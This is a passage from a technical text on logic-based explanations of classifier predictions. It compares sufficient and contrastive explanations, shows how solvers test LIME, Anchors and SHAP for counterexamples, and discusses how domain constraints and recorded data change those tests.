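The pit viper has six contrastive explanations. Five are single features, since changing feathers, milk, backbone, fins or legs alone can change the prediction from reptile to another class. The sixth is tail and venom together. Reptile still has the highest score if only the tail is removed (0.0290 against 0.0079) or only the venom (−0.0445 against −0.0537), but removing both changes the prediction to amphibian. The toad and the viper differ only on the tail and venom tests, out of the seven tests the model uses.

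A contrastive explanation specifies which features to change but not their new values. For example, the viper's number of legs is a contrastive explanation because changing it to six would change the prediction from reptile to bug, although with four legs the prediction would still be reptile.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one element from each set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave it without one from some set. For the viper, a hitting set must contain feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs, and also either tail or venom. This gives exactly two minimal hitting sets, so the viper's only abductive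 explanations are the two that the deletion algorithm found using different orders.

The reasoning behind the theorem is short:

- Suppose a sufficient set had no feature in common with some contrastive explanation. One could then change the class by altering only the features in the contrastive explanation, which would leave the whole sufficient set untouched. But a sufficient set guarantees the class, so this is impossible.
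- Now suppose a set has a feature in common with every contrastive explanation. Then the features outside it contain no complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the class. The set is therefore sufficient.

The difference between contrastive and abductive explanations clarifies what went wrong in Alice's case. Her bank rejected her because she was neither a man nor a property owner, but cited only her lack of property. Changing either fact would have got her the loan, so each is a contrastive explanation. The abductive explanation has to contain both. The bank gave Alice a correct contrastive explanation, but it would mislead her if she thought her lack of property was enough by itself to cause the rejection.

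It follows that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. This is useful for someone who suspects discrimination, because a bank might present an abductive explanation that omits the applicant's sex. If changing her sex could alter the decision, alone or as a necessary part of a larger change, another abductive explanation mentions it. For the viper, the repaired explanation omits venom, but the other one includes it. Hair and teeth occur in no explanation of either kind, so half of Anchors' rule was irrelevant to the model's prediction.

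According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, some researchers call abductive explanations "prime implicant explanations" or "sufficient reasons", and contrastive explanations "necessary reasons".

### How hard the search is

Finding one abductive explanation takes at most one query per feature, but each query searches for a counterexample, which is an NP-complete problem for many types of model. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the model on it, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every case. Solvers still often do well in practice because the worst cases rarely occur.

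An abductive explanation is not always the shortest one. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1. At the input (1,1,1), both "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1" are abductive explanations. The deletion algorithm returns the longer one if it tries removing x1 first.

To find the shortest explanation, one can use hitting sets:

1. Propose the smallest set of features that is consistent with the counterexamples found so far. At the start this is the empty set.
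2. Ask the solver for a counterexample to it.
3. If there is one, note the features on which it differs from the explained input. The explanation must cite at least one of them, or it would cover the counterexample. Return to step 1.
4. If there is none, the proposed set is a shortest sufficient explanation.

In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. The problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is harder than NP. The task is to decide whether a set of a given size exists such that every input it covers has the same class, so searching for a set also requires searching for counterexamples.

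Opinions differ on whether finding the shortest explanation is worth the extra effort. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which the shortest explanations were not much shorter. But on a set of German credit records, Ignatiev and colleagues reduced the average length from 9.0 features to 6.3, although the average repair time rose from 8 seconds to 63.

### Models that are easy to check

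For some types of model, searching for a counterexample takes only polynomial time, so the time needed grows moderately with the size of the model.

A decision tree is the simplest case. For each leaf with a different class, one checks whether the path to it is compatible with the explanation. If it is, any input that satisfies both the path and the explanation is a counterexample. This takes at most one check per leaf. Finding the *shortest* explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

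In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class. A bank's model, for example, might be monotonic in income and savings. Checking an explanation of such a classifier takes only two test inputs, one with every free feature (those the explanation doesn't fix) at its lowest value and one with every free feature at its highest. If both inputs get the same class, so does every input between them.

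Linear classifiers add up a separate contribution from each feature, so one can look for a counterexample by setting every free feature to the value that counts most against the prediction. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent pieces of evidence, allow a similar shortcut, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list them among the easy cases.

A linear model can still mislead people who read its weights as an explanation. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give the example of a classifier that computes −0.8·f1 + 2·f2 + 0.05 and returns +1 if the result is positive. Both features lie between 0 and 1. The second feature has by far the larger weight, so it looks decisive. At the input (0.0526, 0.3), however, the first feature alone is sufficient:

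- With f1 fixed at 0.0526, the worst value for f2 is 0. The result is still about 0.008, so the class is +1 whatever f2 is.
- With f2 fixed at 0.3, the worst value for f1 is 1. The result is −0.15, which changes the class.

The main subject is a classifier with a reject option, which rejects a case and leaves it to a specialist when the result is too close to the boundary between the classes. A rejection means that the result lies between a lower and an upper threshold. A counterexample could lie above the upper threshold or below the lower one, so checking for one requires two queries. Both are linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. The explanation shows the specialist which feature values were enough to cause the rejection.

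An explanation can be quick to compute and still be long. On sonar data with 60 features, Rocha Filho and colleagues computed each explanation in about a second, compared with around four minutes for Anchors, but their explanations included more than 50 features on average. Anchors' explanations were about as long and weren't guaranteed to rule out a different prediction.

### Ensembles of trees

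A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree is easy to check, but the forest is hard to check because a counterexample has to change enough votes at once to change the predicted class. Deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation means answering two hard questions, whether the set has no counterexample and whether dropping any feature would create one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still cite results in which a solver explained large forests faster than Anchors did. They report no comparable success for neural networks, which need their own methods.

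The choice of constraints greatly affects the solver's speed. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), researchers encode random forests purely in logical terms, as paths and majority votes. For boosted trees, they turn the comparison of scores into an optimization problem. The solver looks for the input covered by the explanation on which another class does best against the predicted class, rather than just checking whether that other class can win. If the other class loses even on that input, no counterexample exists.

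Optimization can also show how narrowly a guarantee holds. The viper's reptile score is 0.0827 higher than the next class's score. The repaired explanation also covers an animal without venom, which the model still classifies as a reptile, but with a lead of only 0.0092. The other abductive explanation, which includes venom instead of the tail, guarantees a lead of at least 0.0211.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) addresses this gap for boosted trees with two classes. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha convert the total score S into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−S)) for the positive class, and compute the lowest confidence in the predicted class among all inputs that an explanation covers. For ordinary abductive explanations, this lowest confidence was often much lower than the confidence for the explained input. Their own method lets the user set a minimum confidence and removes a feature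 only if every covered input stays above it. The resulting explanations were only slightly longer than ordinary ones.

Other researchers add conditions about particular cases. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues let the user supply reference examples whose correct class the user is sure of. An explanation must then be sufficient, cover a given number of examples from the predicted class, and cover none from the other class. Sufficiency does not guarantee the last condition, because the model may misclassify a reference example. A sufficient explanation can cover that example without having a counterexample, since the model gives it the same class as everything else the explanation covers, but the explanation would look wrong to the user, who knows the correct class.

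These conditions make the problem as hard as finding the shortest explanation, and sometimes no explanation meets them. The algorithm generates a candidate that treats the examples correctly, then uses a solver to check whether the candidate is sufficient. If it isn't, the algorithm generates another.

### Explanations of sequences of events

The method does not require a machine-learning model. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) apply it to rules about sequences of events. Their example is a delivery robot that must eventually answer each request with a delivery and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. The input is a record of what happened at each moment, and the two classes are compliance and violation. Each feature is an event at a particular time, such as "battery low at step 2".

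Suppose the record has two steps. A request arrives at each step, the robot delivers nothing, and the battery runs low at step 2. "Battery low at step 2" is then an abductive explanation of the violation, because the record ends before the robot could charge, and no change to the other events can repair that. Another abductive explanation is "a request at step 2 and no delivery at step 2". Adding a delivery at step 2 and undoing the low battery makes the record compliant. These two changes form a contrastive explanation, which shares an event with each of the abductive explanations, as the theorem requires.

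The number of queries needed to find one explanation is proportional to the number of features, which here are the events at each time step. Finding all the explanations can take far longer, because there may be hundreds. On a log of sepsis cases, Fionda and colleagues could list every explanation for only 220 of the 844 records before time ran out.

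## How often counterexamples were found

Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver test to measure how often explanations from LIME and Anchors have counterexamples. They trained boosted trees on 80% of each of five public datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. They then used both methods to explain the prediction for every distinct record, and the solver searched the whole feature space for a counterexample to each explanation. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) added the results for SHAP. The table gives the share of explanations that had a counterexample.

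| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | whether a loan turns out bad | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | whether a released prisoner reoffends | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Compas | whether a defendant will reoffend | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
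| German | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

On every dataset except lending, most explanations from all three methods had a counterexample. Anchors, a later method meant to improve on LIME, did better than LIME only on lending. On the German credit data, three of Anchors' 1,000 explanations were sufficient, and two of those contained an unnecessary feature. SHAP's explanations were sufficient in 37% of cases on the same data, but all of those were longer than necessary.

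Ignatiev and colleagues gave LIME one advantage by using a sufficient explanation, which an ordinary user would not have, to set how many features it returned. Even so, 85.3% of LIME's lists for the German data had a counterexample, so LIME usually picked the wrong features despite this help.

### Short rules and long repairs

The lengths of the explanations help explain why lending was so different. The next table compares the average number of features in Anchors' rules with the number after the solver repaired them, or shortened those that were already sufficient. It also gives average times per record in seconds.

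| Dataset | Features in the data | Anchors' rule | After repair | Time for Anchors | Time for the test | Time for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| German | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 8.26 |

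Anchors failed more often on datasets where the repair added more features. On the lending data, the repair added only 0.1 features on average. Repaired explanations there averaged 1.4 features, so more than half must have had only one, which left Anchors little room to stop too early. On the German data, its rules fixed about two features and left 19 free, while a sufficient explanation needed nine on average.

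Testing an explanation took less time than computing it with Anchors on every dataset except the German one. LIME was slower than Anchors on every dataset, taking 0.28 to 0.64 seconds. These times are for small models, and Ignatiev and colleagues expected the difficulty of the search to limit their method on larger ones.

### What the 99.7% figure measures

An explanation fails the solver test if there is even one counterexample anywhere in the feature space, so a rule can meet Anchors' standard of 95% precision and still fail.

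*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), which repeats the results for Anchors, defends the strict standard. Ribeiro and colleagues described an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features irrelevant. If that were literally true, every anchor would be a sufficient explanation and would pass the solver test. But their qualification "(almost) always" allows exceptions, and the test does not. Ignatiev acknowledges that the negative results assume a trustworthy explanation must hold over the entire feature space.

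Marques-Silva and Ignatiev overstate what the figures show. After telling the story of Bessie and Clive, they write that similar situations were observed "with a frequency of up to 99.7%". That figure, for Anchors on the German credit data, does not measure how often two real applicants receive the same explanation and opposite decisions. The solver only has to find some combination of feature values that fits one applicant's explanation and gets the opposite decision. There may be no real applicant with those values, and if there were, Anchors might give them a different explanation.

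Cases like the loan example should be rare when Anchors is used on tabular data. Anchors fills in the free features from real records, so the samples for a given rule come from the same distribution whichever applicant receives it. If at least 95% of those samples are rejections, at most 5% are approvals, so the rule can qualify as an explanation for Clive's rejection but not for Bessie's approval. Both could receive it only if an estimate were badly wrong or the software returned a rule that had missed the threshold. LIME's lists and shortened SHAP lists do not have this safeguard.

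For example, the rule that Anchors gave for the 38-year-old farm worker had 35 counterexamples among real test records. But only 53 test records received that rule as their own explanation, and according to Dasgupta and colleagues, the model predicted the lower income for all 53. When the threshold was loosened to 0.5, the same rule was given to 2,364 records, and again all had the same prediction.

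### Counting the counterexamples

A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish a rule with one exception from a rule that is mostly wrong. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), therefore estimated how many of the inputs a rule covers get the explained class. Model counting is the task of working out how many solutions a logical formula has, whereas a solver only looks for one. ("Model" here is the logician's word for a solution.) They wrote the classifier, the rule and the set of valid inputs as one formula, and calculated:

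> precision(A) = (valid inputs that satisfy A and get the explained class) / (valid inputs that satisfy A)

By this measure, Anchors' rule for the pit viper has a precision of 3/32, or about 9%, if each combination of test outcomes counts once.

The classifiers in the experiment were binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or +1, so they can be translated exactly into logic. Each network had three internal blocks with about 25 neurons per layer, but the formula for the adult data still had around 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting was not feasible at that size, so Narodytska and colleagues used the approximate counter ApproxMC3.

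They ran Anchors on 300 randomly chosen test inputs per dataset, with the usual threshold of 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99. The table gives the average difference between the reported and counted precision, first for all inputs and then for a neighbourhood of the explained input. An input belongs to the neighbourhood if it satisfies the rule and differs from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features.

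| Dataset | Difference, all inputs | Difference, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the adult data, about a third of the combinations that a typical rule covered got the other class. Ignatiev's later summary gives slightly different averages, with a counted precision of 0.67 for adult, 0.87 for lending and 0.75 for recidivism. Restricting the count to similar inputs reduced the share of counterexamples most on adult, but a fifth of the covered neighbours there were still counterexamples.

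The precision figures are somewhat uncertain because each is a ratio of two approximate counts. ApproxMC3 guarantees only an 80% probability that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. Narodytska and colleagues cite a much smaller typical error in practice, 3.7%. Errors of that size in both counts could raise a precision of 0.65 only to about 0.70.

They conclude that Anchors' own estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets. But some of the difference may arise because the two figures measure different quantities. Anchors samples real records, in which some combinations are common and others absent, while the count weights every valid combination equally. The figures can therefore differ widely even if nothing is wrong with the sampling, as in the earlier example with two rare features.

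The datasets also rank differently by the count than by the solver test. Anchors' rules had a counterexample more often on recidivism than on adult, but their counted precision was lower on adult. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so the difference in ranking might not come from the data. It is still consistent with the fact that the share of rules with at least one exception is a poor guide to how many exceptions each rule has.

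### Scores for real inputs

Dasgupta and colleagues measure both consistency and sufficiency over a distribution μ, which stands for the inputs that arise in practice. Let f(x) be the prediction for an input x, and e(x) its explanation. The two scores at x are:

> consistency(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for x′ drawn from μ among the inputs with e(x′) = e(x)
>
> sufficiency(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for x′ drawn from μ among the inputs that e(x) covers

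A method's overall score is the average over all x drawn from μ. For Anchors, the sufficiency score is the average precision of its rules on real inputs. The consistency score is closer to the loan story because it compares people who received the same explanation.

The consistency score also describes how well a reader could guess the prediction from the explanation alone. Suppose the reader knows how often each class occurs with each explanation, and guesses each class that often. The consistency score is the share of those guesses that are correct. Always guessing the most common class for each explanation does at least as well, but at best halves the error. With a consistency score of 0.90, even the best strategy is wrong between 5% and 10% of the time.

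To estimate either score, one takes a sample of n inputs. Let Nᵢ be the number of sampled inputs that share the explanation of input i, and Sᵢ the number of those that also get its class. (For sufficiency, Nᵢ is the number of sampled inputs that the explanation covers.) The estimate is:

> (1/n) · Σ (Sᵢ − 1)/(Nᵢ − 1), where the term is 0 if Nᵢ = 1

Subtracting 1 prevents the comparison of an input with itself. For example, six people apply to a bank for loans. Three receive the explanation "low income", and the bank declines two of them and approves one. Two receive "no debts", and the bank approves both. The last receives "new customer", which nobody else receives. The terms are 0.5 for each of the two declined "low income" applicants, 0 for the approved one, 1 for each "no debts" applicant, and 0 for the last applicant. The estimate is 3/6, or 0.5. Without the sixth applicant it would be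 0.6, even though that applicant's explanation might be good.

### When the score is impossible to estimate

A score of 0 for every unshared explanation pulls the estimate down, and Dasgupta and colleagues work out by how much. Let p(π) be the share of inputs that receive an explanation π. Let q(π) be the share that receive it, for consistency, or that it covers, for sufficiency. The expected squared error of the estimate is at most:

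> 4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)))², summed over all explanations π

The first part shrinks as the sample grows, whatever the method. The second part depends on how often explanations recur. If each explanation goes to one input in 1,000 and the sample has 1,001 inputs, the sum in brackets is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A perfectly consistent method could then appear to score only about 0.63. With 5,001 inputs, the sum falls below 0.01. To keep this sum small, the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations.

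Decision trees provide a check on the estimate, because a tree that explains each prediction by the path that led to it has a true score of 1. On the adult data, a tree with 64 possible paths needed very few test records for an accurate estimate. A tree with 2,048 paths needed 4,300 records for the estimate to reach even 0.9.

No estimator of consistency can work if every input has its own explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two methods for an infinite set of inputs, half of them in each class. One method gives every input a different explanation, so its consistency is 1. The other pairs each input with one from the opposite class and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost certainly contain no complete pair, so its explanations will all be different under either method, and the sample can't be used to tell the two methods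 apart.

Their experiment with movie reviews includes a case like this. They trained a linear model to classify reviews as positive or negative and compared four ways of highlighting words, using five samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors' choice | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
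| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Highlighting all the words has a true score of 1 on both measures, but its estimated score is 0 because no two reviews were identical, so this row is less informative than the others. Anchors did better than highlighting the first word, which has little to do with the prediction, and worse than a method that had access to the model's internals. The absolute values are hard to interpret because rare words lower all of them.

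The figures in the uniqueness column make sense if they are the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews. Dasgupta and colleagues describe uniqueness as the share of reviews whose explanation was unique, but if half the explanations had occurred only once, consistency could not have exceeded 0.50, and it is 0.69 in the first row.

The same effect distorts results for Anchors on tabular data. When Dasgupta and colleagues raised the precision threshold, sufficiency rose but estimated consistency fell, because the stricter rules were more varied and fewer records shared the same rule. A user who looked only at the consistency estimate might choose the lower threshold and get rules with more counterexamples.

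### Scores for LIME and for different populations

Dasgupta and colleagues also reduced LIME's output to the signs of its five largest weights, as they had done with SHAP. LIME's consistency score was 0.72 on the adult data, compared with 0.89 for SHAP, and 0.13 on the chess data, compared with 0.35 for SHAP. Two chess positions with the same simplified LIME explanation therefore usually got different predictions. Uniqueness on the chess data was below 0.1 for both methods, so the low scores cannot be due to explanations that only one position had.

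They also tested counterfactual explanations, which show a similar input with a different prediction. When the explanation listed only the changed features, the score was 0.81 on adult and 0.13 on chess. Someone who is told that a different income would have changed the result learns little about which result they got, particularly when there are many classes.

All these scores depend on the population. To show this, Dasgupta and colleagues split the adult data into two groups. People with incomes of at most $50,000 had a 75% chance of being in the first group, and people with higher incomes had a 25% chance. Of four methods, Anchors with a threshold of 0.7 had the highest consistency in the first group, at 0.934, and SHAP with values rounded to one decimal place had the highest in the second, at 0.885. Dasgupta and colleagues compare this with an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore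 marsupials. Ignoring them might be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

The score of 0.934 is a better guide than the solver test's failure rates to how often the loan story might happen with Anchors. Two people in that group with the same rule got the same prediction at least 93% of the time, even though the estimate counts every unshared rule as a failure. But the group contained disproportionately many low earners, which makes agreement more likely. The result also doesn't cover the German credit data, where the 99.7% figure comes from.

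### More recent tests

The 2019 experiments used small models and the versions of LIME and Anchors available at the time, so their exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared neural network explanations that are guaranteed to be sufficient with those from Anchors and SIS, which both look for sufficient sets of features by sampling. Anchors and SIS were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient.

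*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) does not report how often Anchors' explanations failed. It compares Anchors with guaranteed explanations for linear models that can decline to classify an input, but only on length and computing time. The paper omits tests of faithfulness because the guaranteed explanations are sufficient by construction.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for conflicts between explanations instead of testing each one against the model. Suppose one rule predicts that married people earn more than $50,000, and another predicts that people without a degree earn less. A married person without a degree satisfies both, so at least one of the rules has a counterexample. A solver can find such a conflict from the two rules alone. Siala and colleagues found that Anchors does not prevent these conflicts, which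 Ribeiro and colleagues had considered unlikely.

The same conflicts also appeared inside models made entirely of rules, which people often regard as self-explanatory. In models from the Orange software library, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input. For Boomer, a program that combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy, the figure was 99%. When rules conflict, the model needs a way to decide between them, and a user who sees only one of the rules that applied cannot tell whether it was enough to determine the prediction.

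## Which inputs should count as counterexamples

A solver that searches the whole feature space may refute an explanation with an input that describes a pregnant man or a husband who has never married. Counting such inputs against the explanation seems unfair, because no such person will ever apply for a loan. The failure rates of up to 99.7% that Ignatiev and colleagues found for Anchors include all refutations of this kind.

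Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) develop this objection in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They argue that guaranteed explanations treat all features as independent, so the solver has to check combinations that never occur. The explanations are correct but too long, because some of the features they cite only rule out impossible inputs. Contrastive explanations have a more serious problem, since they may describe a change that nobody could make.

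One can exclude impossible inputs, count only recorded cases, tolerate a small share of counterexamples, or state the region in which an explanation holds. Each choice allows different counterexamples.

### Excluding impossible inputs

A domain constraint is a rule that excludes feature combinations which cannot occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on inputs that break such a rule. If φ(x) means that x obeys all the constraints, the condition for a sufficient explanation becomes:

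> for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and φ(x) is true, then κ(x) = c

If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient takes A and does not take B" shortens to "the patient takes A".

Constraints never make the shortest explanation longer. An explanation with no counterexample in the whole feature space also has none among the possible inputs, and one can then drop any features it no longer needs. Gorji and Rubin show that assigning the impossible inputs to the opposite class, perhaps as a precaution, produces the longest explanations of all. Every impossible input that the explanation covers then becomes a counterexample.

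An example from Yu and colleagues shows both the benefit and the danger. A model predicts whether someone has a high income by going through three rules in order:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not recorded as a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

The model predicts a low income for a separated man whose family role is recorded as "not in family". The abductive explanation is "separated, male and not in family". It must include "separated" because the model would predict a high income for a married man.

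Adding the constraint that every man recorded as "not in family" is separated stops the solver from using a married man as a counterexample, so the explanation shortens to "male and not in family". The constraint is true of the six census records in the example, but it need not hold in general. A married man who lives apart from his wife might also count as "not in family". The shortened explanation covers him, but the model would predict a high income for him. He is a real counterexample, yet the solver reports none.

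The same constraint lengthens the contrastive explanation. Changing the man's marital status was enough to change the prediction without the constraint, but now his family role has to change too, because a married man supposedly cannot be "not in family". In some of Yu and colleagues' tests, constraints increased the smallest contrastive explanation from one feature to 14. The single-feature changes had all relied on combinations that the constraints exclude.

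Constraints can also produce explanations that look odd to readers who forget them. Gorji and Rubin explain a model's prediction that X has won a game of noughts and crosses. X has filled the top row, but one sufficient explanation includes only the facts that O holds the bottom right corner and that three particular squares are empty. Under the rules of the game, O cannot have made a line on such a board, and a draw would require a full board, so X must have won.

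### Learning the constraints from data

Few datasets come with a list of constraints, so Yu and colleagues extract them automatically. They remove the class column and treat each feature value in turn, such as "married", as the class to predict. A solver then lists short rules that predict this value without exception in the training data, such as "if the person is a husband, he is married".

The method produced about 2,000 rules per dataset when applied to 62 versions of 24 public datasets. On records that the solver had not seen, the average rule failed just under 1% of the time. If a dataset has 2,000 rules and each fails for 0.9% of new records, the average new record breaks 18 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records, in which case the constraints would wrongly exclude unusual people as impossible.

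Yu and colleagues suggest testing the rules on further data and discarding the inaccurate ones. They can also apply the deletion algorithm to the constraints to list the ones an explanation depends on. In the income example, a reader would see the claim that every man "not in family" is separated, and could reject it.

They then repeated the solver test for LIME, SHAP and Anchors on three types of model. The table gives the average share of explanations that were sufficient, first over the whole feature space and then with the extracted constraints.

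| Method | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The objection is largely right about these tests. For boosted trees, about two thirds of Anchors' failures disappeared once the solver could no longer use combinations of feature values that the data seemed to exclude. But more than a quarter of Anchors' explanations still had a counterexample that obeyed every constraint. The results also assume that the constraints are true, and a false one can make a method look better than it is. SHAP scored high partly because its explanations were long. Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose value supported the prediction, and most of the sufficient lists included unnecessary features.

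### Counting only recorded cases

In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) check rules only against cases in a dataset, not hypothetical inputs. They call a rule globally consistent if the model gives the same class to every case in the dataset to which the rule applies. The rule must also be true of the explained case and short enough to understand. In an example from *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving credit burden above 73.

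In the loan story, such a rule would have prevented the bank from giving Clive an explanation that also covered Bessie, because her approval was already on record when he applied. If he had applied first, the same explanation might have passed the test, and Bessie would have become its first exception.

Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because the rules summarize what the model predicted and need not reflect how it works. A rule about the length of someone's credit history can hold for every recorded case even if the model never uses that feature.

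The method finds the shortest rule by choosing the fewest conditions that are true of the explained case and together exclude every recorded case with the other class. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard but usually manageable in practice. For numerical features, a further step loosens the thresholds so that the rule covers more cases. The method needs only the recorded predictions, so it works for any model.

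Rudin and Shaposhnik tested it on 9,871 credit applications from the company FICO. On average, their rules for numerical data had 2.1 conditions and covered 1,020 records, and each rule took less than 30 seconds to find. But a tenth of the rules covered 29 records or fewer, which is weak evidence about new applicants. If a rule fails for 10% of the people it describes, there is still a 5% chance that 29 randomly chosen records contain no exception. With 700 records, the failure rate that gives the same 5% chance is only 0.4%. The actual risk is higher in both cases, because the algorithm searches many possible rules for one without exceptions and may find one that has none only by chance.

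### Building rules from counterfactuals

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, object that a database contains only a tiny sample of the customers a rule describes. They want a rule to hold for every combination of feature values, and they build such rules with a program that finds counterfactual explanations.

In their example, a bank declines a 50-year-old customer with four accounts, an income of 500 and debts of 10,000. The rule so far is "aged 50 or under, with at least four accounts". The algorithm continues as follows:

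1. It asks for customers who satisfy the rule but whom the model approves. The program returns one with five accounts and an income of 900, and another with an income of 600 and debts of 2,000.
2. It lists the conditions that are true of the declined customer and exclude each approved one. "At most four accounts" or "income of at most 500" excludes the customer with five accounts. "Income of at most 500" or "debts of at least 10,000" excludes the other.
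3. It adds the smallest set of conditions that excludes both, which is "income of at most 500".
4. It repeats the search with the longer rule, and stops when the program finds no more approved customers.

This is the same covering problem as before, except that the algorithm searches for the cases to exclude instead of taking them from a database. It also resembles the solver method for finding the shortest explanation.

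On the adult census data, Geng and colleagues found that 97.4% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method had a counterexample somewhere in the feature space, compared with 87.0% for Anchors. The impossible-input objection applies here too, because the counterexamples can be combinations of feature values that no census record would contain. Rudin and Shaposhnik never claimed that their rules hold for them.

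Geng and colleagues' own rules passed the test, but that is weaker evidence than passing a solver's check. The program tries only a few values of each feature, so it can miss a counterexample.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Rules that fit all the recorded cases can still conflict. Suppose a bank has four applications on record:

| Applicant | Job | Owns a home | Debts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
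| Ann | no | no | no | declined |
| Ben | yes | no | no | approved |
| Carl | yes | yes | yes | approved |
| Dora | yes | no | yes | declined |

The explanation for Ann's rejection has to mention that she has no job, because that is her only difference from Ben. "No job" is also enough, because both approved applicants have jobs. The explanation for Carl's approval has to mention that he owns a home, because that is his only difference from Dora, and "owns a home" is enough because neither declined applicant owns one. But an unemployed homeowner fits both explanations, so one of them has a counterexample whatever the model decides.

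Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, call a method coherent if its explanations for different classes never fit the same input. They prove that no method for explaining predictions from a sample can meet all of these requirements:

- Each explanation consists of feature values of the explained input.
- There is always at least one explanation.
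- No explanation contains a feature that the sample does not require.
- The explanations are coherent.

Any method must therefore lack at least one desirable property. The bank could add "no home" to Ann's explanation, although its records don't make that necessary. The explanations would then be coherent, but "owns a home" could still have a counterexample that isn't on record. The bank could also refuse to explain some decisions. Amgoud and colleagues describe the first methods that always give an explanation and remain coherent, though their explanations sometimes include unnecessary features.

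They also prove that short explanations based on a sample are unstable as the sample grows. If a method always produces an explanation, fits the recorded cases and includes no unnecessary features, new records can invalidate an earlier explanation. For example, a new application in April might refute an explanation someone received in March.

Despite these weaknesses, recorded cases take little computation to check. Testing an explanation takes a single pass through the records, even for models that are hard to search with a solver.

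### Accepting a small share of counterexamples

If some counterexamples are too rare to matter, one can set a limit on how common they may be. For a threshold δ, a set X of features is δ-relevant for an input v if:

> probability that κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, is at least δ

A probabilistic explanation assumes that x is drawn from a stated distribution. It is a δ-relevant set of feature values, usually one that is as small as possible. Anchors uses the same criterion but estimates the probability from samples. When δ = 1, the distribution cannot produce a counterexample to the explanation. Impossible inputs have zero probability, so they are excluded without a list of constraints.

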